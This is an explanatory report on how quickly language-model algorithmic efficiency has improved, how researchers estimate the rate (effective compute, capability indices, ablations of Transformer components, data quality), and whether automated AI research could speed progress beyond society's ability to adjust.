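# How fast AI algorithms improve, how automated research could speed them up, and whether society can adjust in time

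## The basic terms: technical pace and social adjustment

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT get their abilities from training, a long calculation that adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts text, writes code or solves problems well. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and the largest training runs take more than 10^25 of them. AI has improved partly because companies buy more chips every year, partly because each chip does more for its price, and partly because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. AI systems now do some of that research, so progress in AI could speed up further progress. Meanwhile, workers retrain, legislatures pass laws and courts rule at speeds that depend little on chips. Comparing the two speeds requires a few terms,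 many of which people use loosely.

### Ability against computation

Training computation is what a developer uses once to make a model, and inference computation is what running the model uses each time a user asks a question. A method can reduce one without reducing the other, but the two are often confused in published figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT), gives an example of three estimates with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two of them concern training and the third concerns inference, so they don't all confirm the same number. Here, "efficiency" on its own means training efficiency.

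Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI explains that efficiency with a graph in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026). The horizontal axis shows training computation, on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, and the vertical axis shows ability. With methods and data fixed, more computation gives more ability, so the line slopes upwards. A better method makes every level of ability reachable with less computation, so the whole line moves to the left.

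Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some ability and a new one needs 10^23, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. A developer who still uses 10^24 FLOP now gets what the old method would have given only at 10^25. Researchers call that larger figure effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training computation needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

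A shift of the line therefore has two consequences. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call them the access effect (more people can afford a given ability) and the performance effect (a given budget buys more ability). They also warn against inferring efficiency directly from prices. Training a program to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but cheaper chips account for part of that fall. Algorithmic efficiency excludes gains from chips, but most estimates of it include gains from better training data, which is why Ho prefers the term "software progress".

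The picture also assumes that the new line runs parallel to the old one. The new line may instead be steeper, in which case the saving grows with the size of the training run and the change in method is a scale-dependent improvement.

### What goes on the vertical axis

Ability is harder to define than computation. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the measured rate of progress could depend on which test (or "benchmark") defines the level of performance. A single benchmark also becomes less useful over time, because once every new model scores near 100 per cent, the scores no longer distinguish between them.

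The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, using the models that have sat several of the tests to work out how hard each test is. The statistical model behind it comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each AI model *m* an ability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α, and it predicts:

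score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A large α means scores climb from poor to near-perfect over a narrow range of ability.

The units are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Data in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* illustrate what differences in score mean. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, at about 126, got 92 per cent on a set of school arithmetic problems and 1 per cent on a mock olympiad qualifier. GPT-5, at 150, got 87 per cent on the same qualifier and 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

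A single number is a crude summary of a model's abilities. A model that excels in one narrow field may get a low ECI, and a developer can tune a model to the tests so that it looks more able than it is. The index still serves its main purpose of putting models from different years on one scale.

### Converting rates

Writers may express the same rate as a yearly factor, a halving time, or orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. If required computation falls by a factor of *g* each year, the halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g*.

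| Yearly fall in required computation | Halving time | Orders of magnitude a year | Total fall over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 | 8× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 27× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 125× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 1,000× |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 1.78 | 216,000× |

The 700-fold fall for GPT-2, spread evenly over seven years, is about 2.5× a year, or a halving roughly every nine months. The last column is useful for comparing estimates that look close, because differences in annual rates compound. Rates of 3× and 10× a year differ by a factor of 37 after three years.

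Combined growth can be calculated by multiplying yearly factors or adding orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training computation behind leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. If efficiency also rises 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude (0.70 + 0.48), and doubles about every three months.

### Fast, accelerating, self-sustaining

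If efficiency improves 3× a year for a decade, the total gain is about 59,000-fold. This progress is fast, but it isn't accelerating in the sense that matters here, even though the curve seems to explode in the last two years on a linear scale. The growth rate is the same every year.

Acceleration means that the growth rate itself rises, for example from 3× one year to 5× the next and 10× the year after. ECI scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of computation, so steady exponential growth in effective compute appears as a straight line and acceleration as an upward bend. Ho and colleagues fitted their data on leading models and found such a bend in April 2024, after which ability rose 1.95 times as fast. Their method also reported a bend in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained none, so the result is only a reason to look closer. Even a real bend can have many causes,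 including a good new method or a jump in spending.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim. It means that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the stock of chips and every other outside input stopped growing, because each generation of systems would do more and better research on the next. If progress slowed down under those conditions, feedback might still exist but be too weak to sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues stress this distinction because feedback alone is common. Engineers, for example, have long used computers to design better computers. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which ability goes to infinity in finite time. Other writers use the term for any rapid loop of self-improvement.

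The feedback would occur through automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. The term covers both a program that writes half of an engineer's code and one that chooses its own questions and runs its own experiments. The usual measure of partial automation is research uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise the output of human researchers. A team that uses AI tools to finish two months' work in one has an uplift of 2. This need not double the pace of AI progress, because experiments also need chips, which faster coding does not supply. Inference efficiency also matters, because the less a system costs to run, the more copies a laboratory can use for research.

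Being able to automate research is also different from doing it. Cunningham and colleagues treat research as automatable once AI alone can make improvements at least equal to those human researchers make at the same cost. Laboratories might keep employing people after that because of regulation, or simply because habits change slowly.

Two terms from economics describe how strong these links are. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If one per cent more researchers yields 0.4 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.4. The return to research effort is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, when both grow at constant rates. Effort includes people, experimental computation and AI labour. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, the return is 1.

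### Frontier and catch-up progress

So far this report has used "progress" for two things that can move at very different speeds. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) distinguishes them in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Frontier progress is an increase in the best capability anyone can achieve. Catch-up progress is a reduction in the computation needed to match a capability that someone has already achieved.

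Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training computation. To measure frontier progress, researchers must estimate how capable a model the methods of 2012 would have produced with today's computing budgets. Nobody has run that experiment, so they extrapolate from smaller ones.

Catch-up may well be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that a capability is achievable and sometimes know how to achieve it. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the ability of the language model BERT for about 3 per cent of its training computation. Distillation of this kind requires the larger model to exist first. It reduces the computation needed to reach existing levels of capability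 but doesn't raise the highest level, so multiplying a catch-up rate by a training budget gives a misleading figure for effective compute at the frontier.

Scher's own estimate for catch-up is 16× to 60× a year, while earlier work found 3× a year for the main phase of training. At 3× a year, the computation needed for an ability falls to a hundredth in a little over four years. At 60×, this takes about thirteen and a half months. The adaptation buffer is the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and the point when it is widely and cheaply available. Pilz and colleagues regard it as the critical period for building defences, because the largest spenders will probably encounter a dangerous ability before anyone else does. The buffer can also end overnight if a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers set by training, because everyone then has access to the ability,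 whatever training costs.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventors into general use. It can lag behind cheap availability, since a firm may ignore an affordable system for years. The time available to adjust therefore differs between social processes. For protection against misuse, it is the adaptation buffer, because a criminal group needs only one working copy. Workers' time to adjust depends on diffusion, since a payroll clerk's job is safe until employers change how they run payroll.

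### What counts as adjustment

Adjustment here means a response that has taken effect. For workers, it means having a new or changed job that supports them; enrolling in a retraining course is not enough. For law, it means an enforced rule that covers the new situation, which usually requires a statute, then detailed regulations, then some court rulings. A public decision counts as adjustment when people have had the chance to understand a choice and their institutions have made it while it was still open. Protection against misuse counts when the defence is in place, so a software flaw must be repaired, not just found.

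Adjustment time is how long such a process takes to respond to a change. It varies enormously between processes. Some of the time is spent on work, such as drafting or testing, that more people or better tools could shorten, and some is spent waiting for an election, or for a child to grow up and choose another trade. Faster change leaves less time to adjust, and Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that it also raises the costs of transition. They mention that some economists make this argument about the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that displaced many American factory workers.

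If a law takes five years and required computation halves every 7.6 months, about eight halvings will occur between the problem and the remedy. The central question is therefore which of these processes can still affect outcomes when the technology changes many times within one adjustment time.

Views on whether society can adjust in time fall into four broad groups. Some people expect adjustment to fail, because institutions built for slower change will always be responding to a situation that has passed. Others think firms and governments will adopt AI slowly enough for society to adapt much as it did to earlier technologies. A third group expects AI to speed up adjustment by helping people learn, draft laws, deliberate and build defences. A fourth group thinks governments and companies should slow the technology down if society cannot adjust faster.

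## How fast AI algorithms have been improving

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about as much computation to train as gpt-oss-20b, a small model the company released in 2025. But gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared these two with other GPT models and found that the computation needed to reach a given MMLU score fell by a factor of roughly 2 to 5 each year.

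That comparison covers one company and one test. Estimating a general rate requires many models, with a release date, a measure of ability and an estimate of training computation for each. Companies often keep training computation secret, and most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, so researchers work with short lists of models. They have two main ways to estimate a rate from such a list.

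### A falling line at fixed ability

The simpler method holds ability constant. A researcher picks a level, say 30 points on some index, and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less computation than any before. The researcher plots these models' computation, in factors of ten, against their dates and fits a straight line, whose slope is the rate of improvement. The researcher repeats this at other levels and combines the slopes.

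Aaron Scher used this method to estimate catch-up progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For models from 2023 to 2025, he took computation figures from Epoch AI and ability scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The median slope was 16× a year. He also averaged the slopes using subjective weights and got 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60.

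A few extremely steep lines pull the mean far above the median, which is less sensitive to them. Ho notes that at one level, the required computation appeared to fall 30,000-fold in a year. Taking other evidence into account, Scher expects an improvement of about 20× in the coming year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

Ho and colleagues used falling lines to check their main estimate. They cut their ability scale into overlapping bands and fitted a line in each band that contained at least three successive record-holders. Of the ten bands that qualified, three gave 3× a year or less and two gave 300× or more, with a median of around 10×. They consider the method quite unreliable, and its results do vary widely between bands.

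Each line has so few points that one unusual pair of models can badly distort its slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. The two companies probably differed in how efficiently they trained their models, and fitting a line through release dates doesn't separate such differences from progress over time.

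The line also follows the model that used the least training compute at each date, so underestimating the compute for a single model can determine the slope. And if developers tune newer models to the tests, the line falls faster than real ability justifies. Ho and colleagues checked for such tuning by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies report scores with those on which they don't. Models did better on the reported benchmarks by 0.12 units of the paper's ability scale, on which the best models gain 0.55 units a year, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

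### A statistical model of ability

The other method uses all the models at once, but has to assume how ability depends on computation. Ho and colleagues use this equation:

C = k × ln F + b

Here C is a model's ability, F is its training computation, and ln is the natural logarithm. k is how much ability increases with extra computation, and b represents the quality of the training recipe, meaning both algorithms and data. If b rises while k stays the same, the whole line on Ho's graph of ability against computation moves up, which is the same as moving left.

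Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share one recipe, because differences in ability among them should then come from computation alone. Ho and colleagues had enough data on three such families, each a generation of Meta's Llama with four models, and found an average k of 0.168. They then subtracted k × ln F from each model's ability to get b, which rose by 0.297 a year among the models that set new records. They therefore estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

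Cunningham and colleagues compare this kind of estimate to the way economists measure productivity, as whatever growth in output the growth in inputs leaves unexplained. The trouble with a leftover is that it collects every error made elsewhere. A small error in k matters a lot here:

| Family used to find k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× |
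| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical error included, the results from the three families are together consistent with anything from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

Fitting k to every model with a known training budget avoids relying on a dozen Llama models, but budgets have grown as recipes have improved, so it is hard to tell from the data which raised ability. When Ho and colleagues ignored release dates in estimating k, they attributed some of the improvement in recipes to computation, and the rate for record-setting models fell to 2.7×. In the same paper, using largely the same data, they got 20× when they fitted computation and date together in an ordinary regression.

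The estimate also depends on which models count as the frontier. A company can build the most capable model yet by spending heavily on an ordinary recipe. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best recipes (the highest b) instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose from 6× to 9×.

One of Ho's papers modelled software quality as depending only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Ho accepts that this is false, and reports an argument from Parker Whitfill, who has published his own estimate, that it could bias the estimated rate in either direction. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". True growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

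Suppose, for example, that one laboratory trains with ten times as much computation as another and its recipe is three times as efficient. Its effective compute is then 30 times as large. Assuming that the recipes are equal means attributing the whole improvement to the tenfold difference in computation, which makes the estimate of k almost 50% too high. At a constant training budget, a true efficiency gain of 10× a year would then look like slightly less than 5×. If the laboratories with less computation had the better recipes, the estimate of k would be too low and the efficiency gain would look too large.

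Neither method has enough data to test whether gains depend on the scale of training. The statistical model simply assumes that they don't.

### The estimates together

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach avoids some of these problems by using a contest as a stand-in for progress since GPT-2 in 2019. Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed prediction error in the shortest time on eight chips. Everyone uses the same text, and every record is fully documented. Gundlach finds that the computation required fell about 30-fold in seven years, or 1.6× a year. Including better data and better use of data brings the total closer to 300-fold, or 2.2× a year, but the data portion relies on sketchy information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2. Some of the winning techniques probably don't work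 on large models, and the contest can't capture improvements that only help at large scale.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of inference has fallen. It calculates the cost of running each model on a benchmark, counting every token (a word or piece of a word) the model read or wrote, and fits the logarithm of that cost to the model's score and the date. Among models that gave the best score for the money, the cost of reaching a given score in science or mathematics fell 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and autumn 2025. Cheaper chips and stronger competition account for some of that. To remove the effect of competition, the paper looks only at models with published weights, which any firm can host and which should therefore sell near cost. Adjusting for the fall in hardware prices as well leaves a decline of about 3× a year.

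The oldest figure in common use comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by Ho and others. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about 3× a year from 2012 to 2023. That estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's view had changed by February 2026, when he guessed 10× a year for all training computation, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×, and said his answer might vary from day to day.

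| Source | Method | Period | What it measures | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Mainly statistical model | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, later data) |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Statistical model | 2023–2025 | Training, record-setting models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Statistical model | 2023–2025 | Training | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
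| Ho and colleagues, check | Falling lines | 2023–2025 | Training at fixed ability | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across bands |
| Scher | Falling lines | 2023–2025 | Catch-up, including gains from post-training | 16× (median), 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200× (80%) around his own guess of 20× |
| Ho, February 2026 | Judgement | Recent years | All training computation | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| Gundlach | Contest records | 2019–2026 | Training a small model, data and size fixed | 1.6× | None given |
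| Gundlach and colleagues | Fit of cost to score and date | 2024–2025 | Inference | About 3× | None for the adjusted figure |

Many of these numbers measure different things, so a high one doesn't refute a low one. Gundlach's 1.6× measures how much better people have become at training one small model on one set of texts. Scher's 16× measures the drop in resources needed to match an existing model by any available means, including training on that model's outputs. One of the two 3× figures covers pre-training up to 2023, and the other covers running finished models after that.

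Estimates also disagree for reasons other than definition. Ho and colleagues got 2.7×, 6× and 20× for roughly the same quantity by changing how they estimated k.

The table's estimates for 2023 to 2025 are mostly higher than the one for 2012 to 2023, but they don't show that algorithmic progress has sped up, because the later studies measure ability differently and include some gains from post-training. Ho thinks progress may have sped up but isn't sure.

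People inside AI companies have data that outsiders lack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year, up from 1.68× in a paper his team published in 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes him and says his figure may include some double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the difficulty of coordinating them cuts the share of their capacity it can use from 60 to 40 per cent. If its engineers then get the share back to 60, the company might record a 1.5× gain in efficiency, but anyone who multiplies that gain by the growth in chips counts the same improvement twice. The essay estimates that better learning algorithms alone have brought a total gain of less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. This excludes better data and the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language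 models.

### The gap in post-training data

After pre-training, developers train a model further to follow instructions and to reason through problems step by step. This post-training has become central to the leading models, but developers haven't published enough about how much computation it uses to establish a trend. Scher's estimate and the later one by Ho and colleagues include some of its benefits, because better post-training raises test scores, but the computation figures mostly cover pre-training. An estimate that includes the benefits of post-training but not its computation will be too high, while one limited to pre-training misses a large part of what laboratories now work on.

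The available figures are rough. Ho lists a 2023 study in which single post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would, and another that puts the gain from early reasoning models at about 10× on science and mathematics tests. These are one-off gains, so it is hard to infer a yearly rate from them. Anthropic used a yearly rate of 3× in its safety policy but called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning. It is strange that such an important number has so little evidence behind it, and only the companies could easily improve the estimate.

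### Estimates from late 2026

Newer work has mostly reused these results. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its publications on the subject, includes several from the summer and autumn of 2026, but judging by their titles, none gives a new estimate of the rate. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, still cites a range of 3× to 60× a year. Catch-up progress is the relevant kind there, because the paper addresses the risk that dangerous models could eventually be trained on small, unmonitored clusters of chips.

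In October, Tadepalli (2026) combined four existing estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to work out how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. That number depends on inference, so he relied mainly on the result from *The Price of Progress* and used three training estimates as a check. The combined rate is 0.92 in natural logarithms, or about 2.5× a year, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. This is lower than Ho's guess of 10×, partly because it mainly reflects inference, which Ho was not estimating. Combining the estimates can't correct errors that the original studies share.

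### What a rate is worth in ability

We can also judge these rates by how much visible progress they would produce. Ability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so it is convenient to measure gains in e-folds, which are increases by a factor of e (about 2.72). If each e-fold adds r points on the ECI, an efficiency gain of g× a year adds r × ln g points a year.

The results of Ho and colleagues imply a value for r. GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on their original scale, and the same models score 150 and 130 on the ECI. One unit on the original scale is therefore about 24 ECI points, so their k of 0.168 equals 4 ECI points per e-fold.

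A cruder calculation gives a higher value. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of effective compute at about 10× a year, which it describes as conservative. If that growth produces 15 ECI points a year, each e-fold increase in effective compute adds 15 ÷ ln 10, or about 6.5 points.

| Yearly growth | Points a year at r = 4 | Points a year at r = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, 1.6× | 1.9 | 3.1 |
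| Efficiency, 3× | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| Efficiency, 6× | 7.2 | 11.6 |
| Efficiency, 10× | 9.2 | 15.0 |
| Training computation, 5× | 6.4 | 10.5 |

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In its data, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 that month and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 two years later. Those two scores alone give a slightly higher rate of nearly 15 points a year.

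At 6.5 points per e-fold, an efficiency gain of 3× adds about 7 points, or half of the observed rise. But training computation has also been growing 5× a year, which should add another 10.5 points, and the total of 17.6 is higher than the observed rise. At 4 points per e-fold, the same growth rates give 10.8 points, which is too low. They match the observed rise only if r, the number of points per e-fold, is between about 5.2 and 5.5.

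We can also run the calculation backwards to find how fast efficiency must have grown to account for a rise of 14 to 15 ECI points a year. The answer is 6.6× to 8.5× a year if r is 4, but only 1.7× to 2× if r is 6.5. The ECI trend is therefore compatible with most of the training estimates in the table, and we would need a better measurement of r to use it to tell which is right. The agreement between 6.6× and the main estimate of Ho and colleagues isn't independent support for their estimate, because the value of 4 comes from their own model.

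The trend is evidence against using catch-up rates for the frontier. Even at 4 points per e-fold, an efficiency gain of 60× a year would add 16 points without any growth in computation, which is more than the whole observed rise.

It is doubtful that r is constant. For models without step-by-step reasoning, Epoch AI finds a rise of only 6 ECI points a year. Fivefold annual growth in training computation should produce slightly more than that at r = 4, even without better algorithms. Either training computation for these models grew more slowly than the general trend, or each e-fold increase in computation improved ability less than the Llama models suggest.

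Reasoning models complicate the calculation further because they use extra computation every time they answer a question, which the equation doesn't include. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration of April 2024 roughly coincided with the arrival of these models. Some of what looks like faster progress in training efficiency may therefore come from using more computation for inference.

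## Where the efficiency gains come from

These rates don't show which discoveries produced them. A rate of 3× a year could come from hundreds of small tricks, from one or two big ones, or from better training text. An AI system that automates research by finding small tricks won't speed up progress much if most of the past gains came from other sources.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains to particular changes. They started from the total 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* had estimated for 2012 to 2023, and rebuilt old methods to see how much of it they could explain.

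### Taking a modern model apart

The first experiments used a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In an ablation, researchers replace one component with an older version, retrain the model and measure how much more computation it needs to reach the same prediction error.

| Component | What it does | Gain from the modern version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Transforms the signal inside each layer | 1.17× |
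| Position encoding | Keeps track of word order | 1.44× |
| Normalisation | Rescales signals between layers | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.87× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying such gains together exaggerates the total. The separate results implied that putting back four of the old components at once (all but the optimiser) would make the model need 3.4× as much computation, but when the team tried it, the model needed only 1.3× as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do far worse than in the original Model T. They also found that papers introducing a method tend to report bigger gains than later papers that include it only for comparison.

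The team then compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one token at a time while carrying a running memory. The Transformer reached the same error with 6.3× less computation. For three changes they hadn't tested, they took estimates from other papers: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These gains multiply to about 60×, which leaves a factor of more than 350× still to explain.

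### Gains that grow with scale

The missing factor could be there if some changes help large models more than small ones. To test this, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the results of each design:

L − 1.9 = a × T^(−α)

L is the prediction error, T is training computation, and 1.9 is the error that would remain even with unlimited computation, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as computation grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. When a Transformer gets ten times more computation, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about 24 times, more to match the Transformer's reduction in error. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4× with each tenfold increase in its computation.

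This makes the Transformer a scale-dependent improvement. Its measured advantage grew from 6.3× at about 10^15 operations to 26× at about 3 × 10^16 (7.9× and 29× in a revision of the paper). But the old and new versions of the Transformer had nearly the same exponent (0.089 and 0.093), so the changes in the table of components seem to help about equally at every scale tested.

Gundlach and colleagues find another scale-dependent change in how developers divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. Under Kaplan scaling, the rule many followed after 2020, ten times more computation meant a model 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times more data. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. The old rule came from experiments on small models, and following it wasted little computation at moderate scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculate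 that the correction reduced the computation needed for a leading training run by a factor of 3.7 in 2023 and nearly 10 in 2025.

They then extended the LSTM and Transformer curves to the size of those runs:

| Source of the gain | 2023 frontier (1.3 × 10^22 operations) | 2025 frontier (2 × 10^23 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 725× | 846× |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7× | Nearly 10× |
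| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | About 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 91 per cent of the 2025 total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The 2023 total is about a third of the 22,000× gain that the team set out to explain.

On this account, much of the progress that looked like a steady flow of inventions came from growing computation, which kept increasing the gains from two old inventions. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the paper's figures to calculate the gain for a fixed computation budget. At 10^18 operations, the gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, and required computation would have halved every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that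 155× would still have come from the switch to Transformers.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same modern design every year, using more computation each time. Its efficiency grows 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but Gundlach and colleagues find a constant 2× advantage over an ordinary Transformer without mixture of experts, which means no growth. A fast historical rate therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone is currently finding better methods.

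### Why the extrapolation is fragile

With the fitted exponents, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 440-fold between 3 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^23 operations. Because that range spans nearly seven factors of ten, the result depends heavily on the exponents. If better tuning raised the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.072, the advantage would grow only about 100-fold.

Better tuning could plausibly improve the LSTM results. The team found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and couldn't try many settings at every size. Turning off one technique, called dropout, cut the error of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. In a similar case, researchers long thought that a simple optimiser called SGD was inherently worse for Transformers, until a study showed that the right settings nearly close the gap.

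The result also depends on the assumed minimum error of 1.9, and other studies have found values from 1.68 to 2.01. The revised paper lowers the central estimate for the 2023 frontier to 3,360×, and checks on the assumptions give results from 485× to 35,860×. The rough match with the earlier estimate of 22,000× is also weak support, because that estimate is very uncertain.

The evidence that these efficiency gains grow with scale is stronger than the evidence for how much they grow. The team measured the rise from 6.3× to 26× directly, and an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do. Forethought adds that the paper may understate scale dependence by treating mixture of experts as a constant 2× gain. One study puts that gain at 7× for 10^22 operations and another at 20× for 10^20, but both find that it grows with computation.

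### What the experiments left out

The experiments cover methods up to mid-2023, mostly changes to the model's design, and measure success by prediction error. They leave out most of the methods behind today's reasoning models.

The contest to train a small GPT-2 gives some reason to take this seriously. Its 30-fold saving came without any change to the training text, while the old and new Transformers in the ablations differ in efficiency by only 1.3×. Newer techniques probably explain part of the difference. The contest model is also much larger than the one in the ablations, whose 3.6 million parameters may be too few to show the benefit of some methods.

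In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes allows for missing methods by raising the gain from mixture of experts to 3× and adding another 2× for omitted tricks. That brings him to his figure of up to 10× since 2018 for better learning algorithms. He puts other work in separate categories. Some innovations let a model handle much longer documents, and he doesn't know how to express their value as efficiency. Tuning programs to particular chips can save a lot at first, but the savings are limited because nobody can use more than 100 per cent of a chip. He also doesn't count training a model to reason step by step as efficiency, because it mostly gives the model new abilities.

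Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600× less. He suggests that this drop could be 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning to the chips and 8× from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account is possible, and nobody has measured them separately. He also says he has no experience training language models.

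### Better data

In that breakdown, data is the largest single factor. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data matters most in general. In his experience, few purely algorithmic changes in the past few years have had a massive effect. The main exceptions he names are reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, and mid-training, an extra phase between pre-training and post-training. Both depend on having the right data. He also lists a few smaller improvements, such as a newer optimiser called Muon, but thinks better data has a much larger effect than most of them. He therefore objects to calling all progress that computation doesn't explain "algorithmic progress".

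This can be true even though the LSTM experiments account for most of the 22,000× gain with almost no help from data, because that gain concerns prediction error, not benchmark scores. Prediction error depends on the test text, so a model trained on carefully chosen textbooks may be no better at predicting ordinary web pages but much better at answering science questions. Data could therefore contribute little to the 22,000× and a great deal to benchmark scores.

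In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments to compare how much models and data contributed to progress. They tested model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, and datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText (2019) holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb (2025) draws on the whole web and uses a trained program to select the text most likely to improve a model. Data contributed more, but Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered much less from 2019 to 2024.

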